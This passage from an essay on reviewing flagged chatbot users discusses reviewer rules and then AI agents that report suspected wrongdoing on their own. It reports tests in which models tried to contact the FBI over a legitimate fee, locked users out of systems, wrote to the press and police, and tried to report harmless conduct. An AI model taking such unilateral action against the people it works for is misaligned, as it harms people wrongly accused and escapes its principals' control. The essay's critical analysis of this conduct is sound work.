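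When the user can't see the full reasons, a second reviewer should read the complete file and the user's answer, preferably before seeing the first reviewer's decision. An outside body could do this review only if it received the evidence, and Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) confirms that social networks seldom supply it in disputes over suspended accounts.

The effect of adding a second reviewer depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose each misses 30 per cent of real threats and wrongly refers 1 per cent of harmless users, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If either can refer a user alone, together they miss 9 per cent of the threats and wrongly refer about 2 per cent of the harmless users. If both must agree, they wrongly refer one harmless user in 10,000 but miss 51 per cent of the threats.

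A company could use both rules. It could require agreement for permanent bans, with a temporary restriction in the meantime, and let a single worried reviewer send a possible attack to outside experts. Under the second rule, the employees who reportedly wanted to call the police about Van Rootselaar could have sent the case to outside experts without their managers' approval.

### What a reviewer may read

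People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and few expect an employee to read those conversations. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and are bound by confidentiality. The reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and relevant patterns of behaviour over time.

These limits protect the great majority of users, but they can also lead reviewers to suspect harmless users or miss dangerous ones. A reviewer who sees only the message "he dies on Saturday" may take it for a plan, even if the forty earlier messages were about a role-playing game. A reviewer may also dismiss a violent story without knowing that the same person asked about guns the week before. O'Leary defended the decision in 2025 as based on "what we could see at that time", which did not include the second account.

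A reviewer's access could increase with the seriousness of the case. The reviewer would start with the flagged conversation, and would need a colleague's approval and a recorded reason to open others. This would be better than giving every reviewer access to everything. Most flags are presumably wrong, so with full access the company would be reading innocent people's private conversations in order to clear them.

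Asking the user is often less intrusive than either. The novelist can choose to send a chapter without reviewers reading her conversations about her divorce. Privacy is therefore a reason to give users a hearing, although it is usually treated as an obstacle to careful review.

### When the model makes the accusation

In all these cases, software raised a flag and the company decided whether to tell anyone else. An AI agent with an email account can report its concerns to outsiders directly, without the company making that decision.

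An early example comes from *Vending-Bench* (2025), a test by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business and pays a fee of $2 a day. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly believed that its stock had arrived, failed to fill the machine and decided to close the business. The simulation had no way to close the business, so it kept charging the fee. The model concluded that someone was stealing from it and tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI, though no real message was sent. It described the charges accurately, but the fee was legitimate, as the operator it accused could have quickly explained.

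Later models could make much more plausible accusations. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes tests in which the model found evidence of serious wrongdoing, had access to tools such as email, and was instructed to act boldly. It often took bold action, in some cases locking users out of systems or writing to the press and law enforcement. Anthropic warned that the model could act in error if people gave it incomplete or misleading information.

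In October 2025 Anthropic published tests with Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to probe others in simulated situations. Several developers' models sometimes tried to report an organisation whose documents appeared to show misconduct. They were more likely to do so when given a lot of autonomy, and the apparent involvement of the organisation's leaders also influenced them. Some tried to report plainly harmless conduct, such as putting sugar in sweets or releasing clean water into the sea. Anthropic suggested that the models may have been following the pattern of a whistleblowing story more than weighing the harm. The scenarios were artificial, so they can't show how often an agent in an ordinary office would do this.

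In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave, Anthropic tells Claude to "basically rule out unauthorized whistleblowing", at least for now. Anthropic accepts that Claude could in principle be justified in reporting severe misconduct to an outside authority once it has exhausted other options. But Anthropic does not think Claude's judgement is good enough yet, sees mistakes as high-stakes, and notes that society has no arrangements for receiving such reports. Claude may still raise concerns with the people it works for, refuse to continue, or use a reporting channel that someone with the authority to do so has opened to it.

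Anthropic concedes that the rule can depart from what an exemplary professional would do. If everyone who instructs the agent is part of a fraud, an internal objection will achieve nothing, and the victims may never find out. The rule still seems right for now. A human whistleblower can usually ask a colleague what a strange payment was for, and investigators can question her about what she saw. An agent may have only a folder of documents, which could be drafts, a training exercise or a forgery by someone who wants a rival investigated. The person it accuses has no say in the report and may first hear of it from the police.

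The law is also unprepared. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) asks whether the EU's protection for whistleblowers covers people who delegate the task to an AI agent, and who is liable when a machine's report is wrong. The paper describes its proposal as closer to auditing than to whistleblowing. An employer could apply that idea by letting its agent report suspicions only to a named compliance officer outside the team concerned, with links to the original documents. The officer could then ask the accused employee about the payment before anyone calls the authorities, unless there was a real danger that the employee would destroy the evidence.
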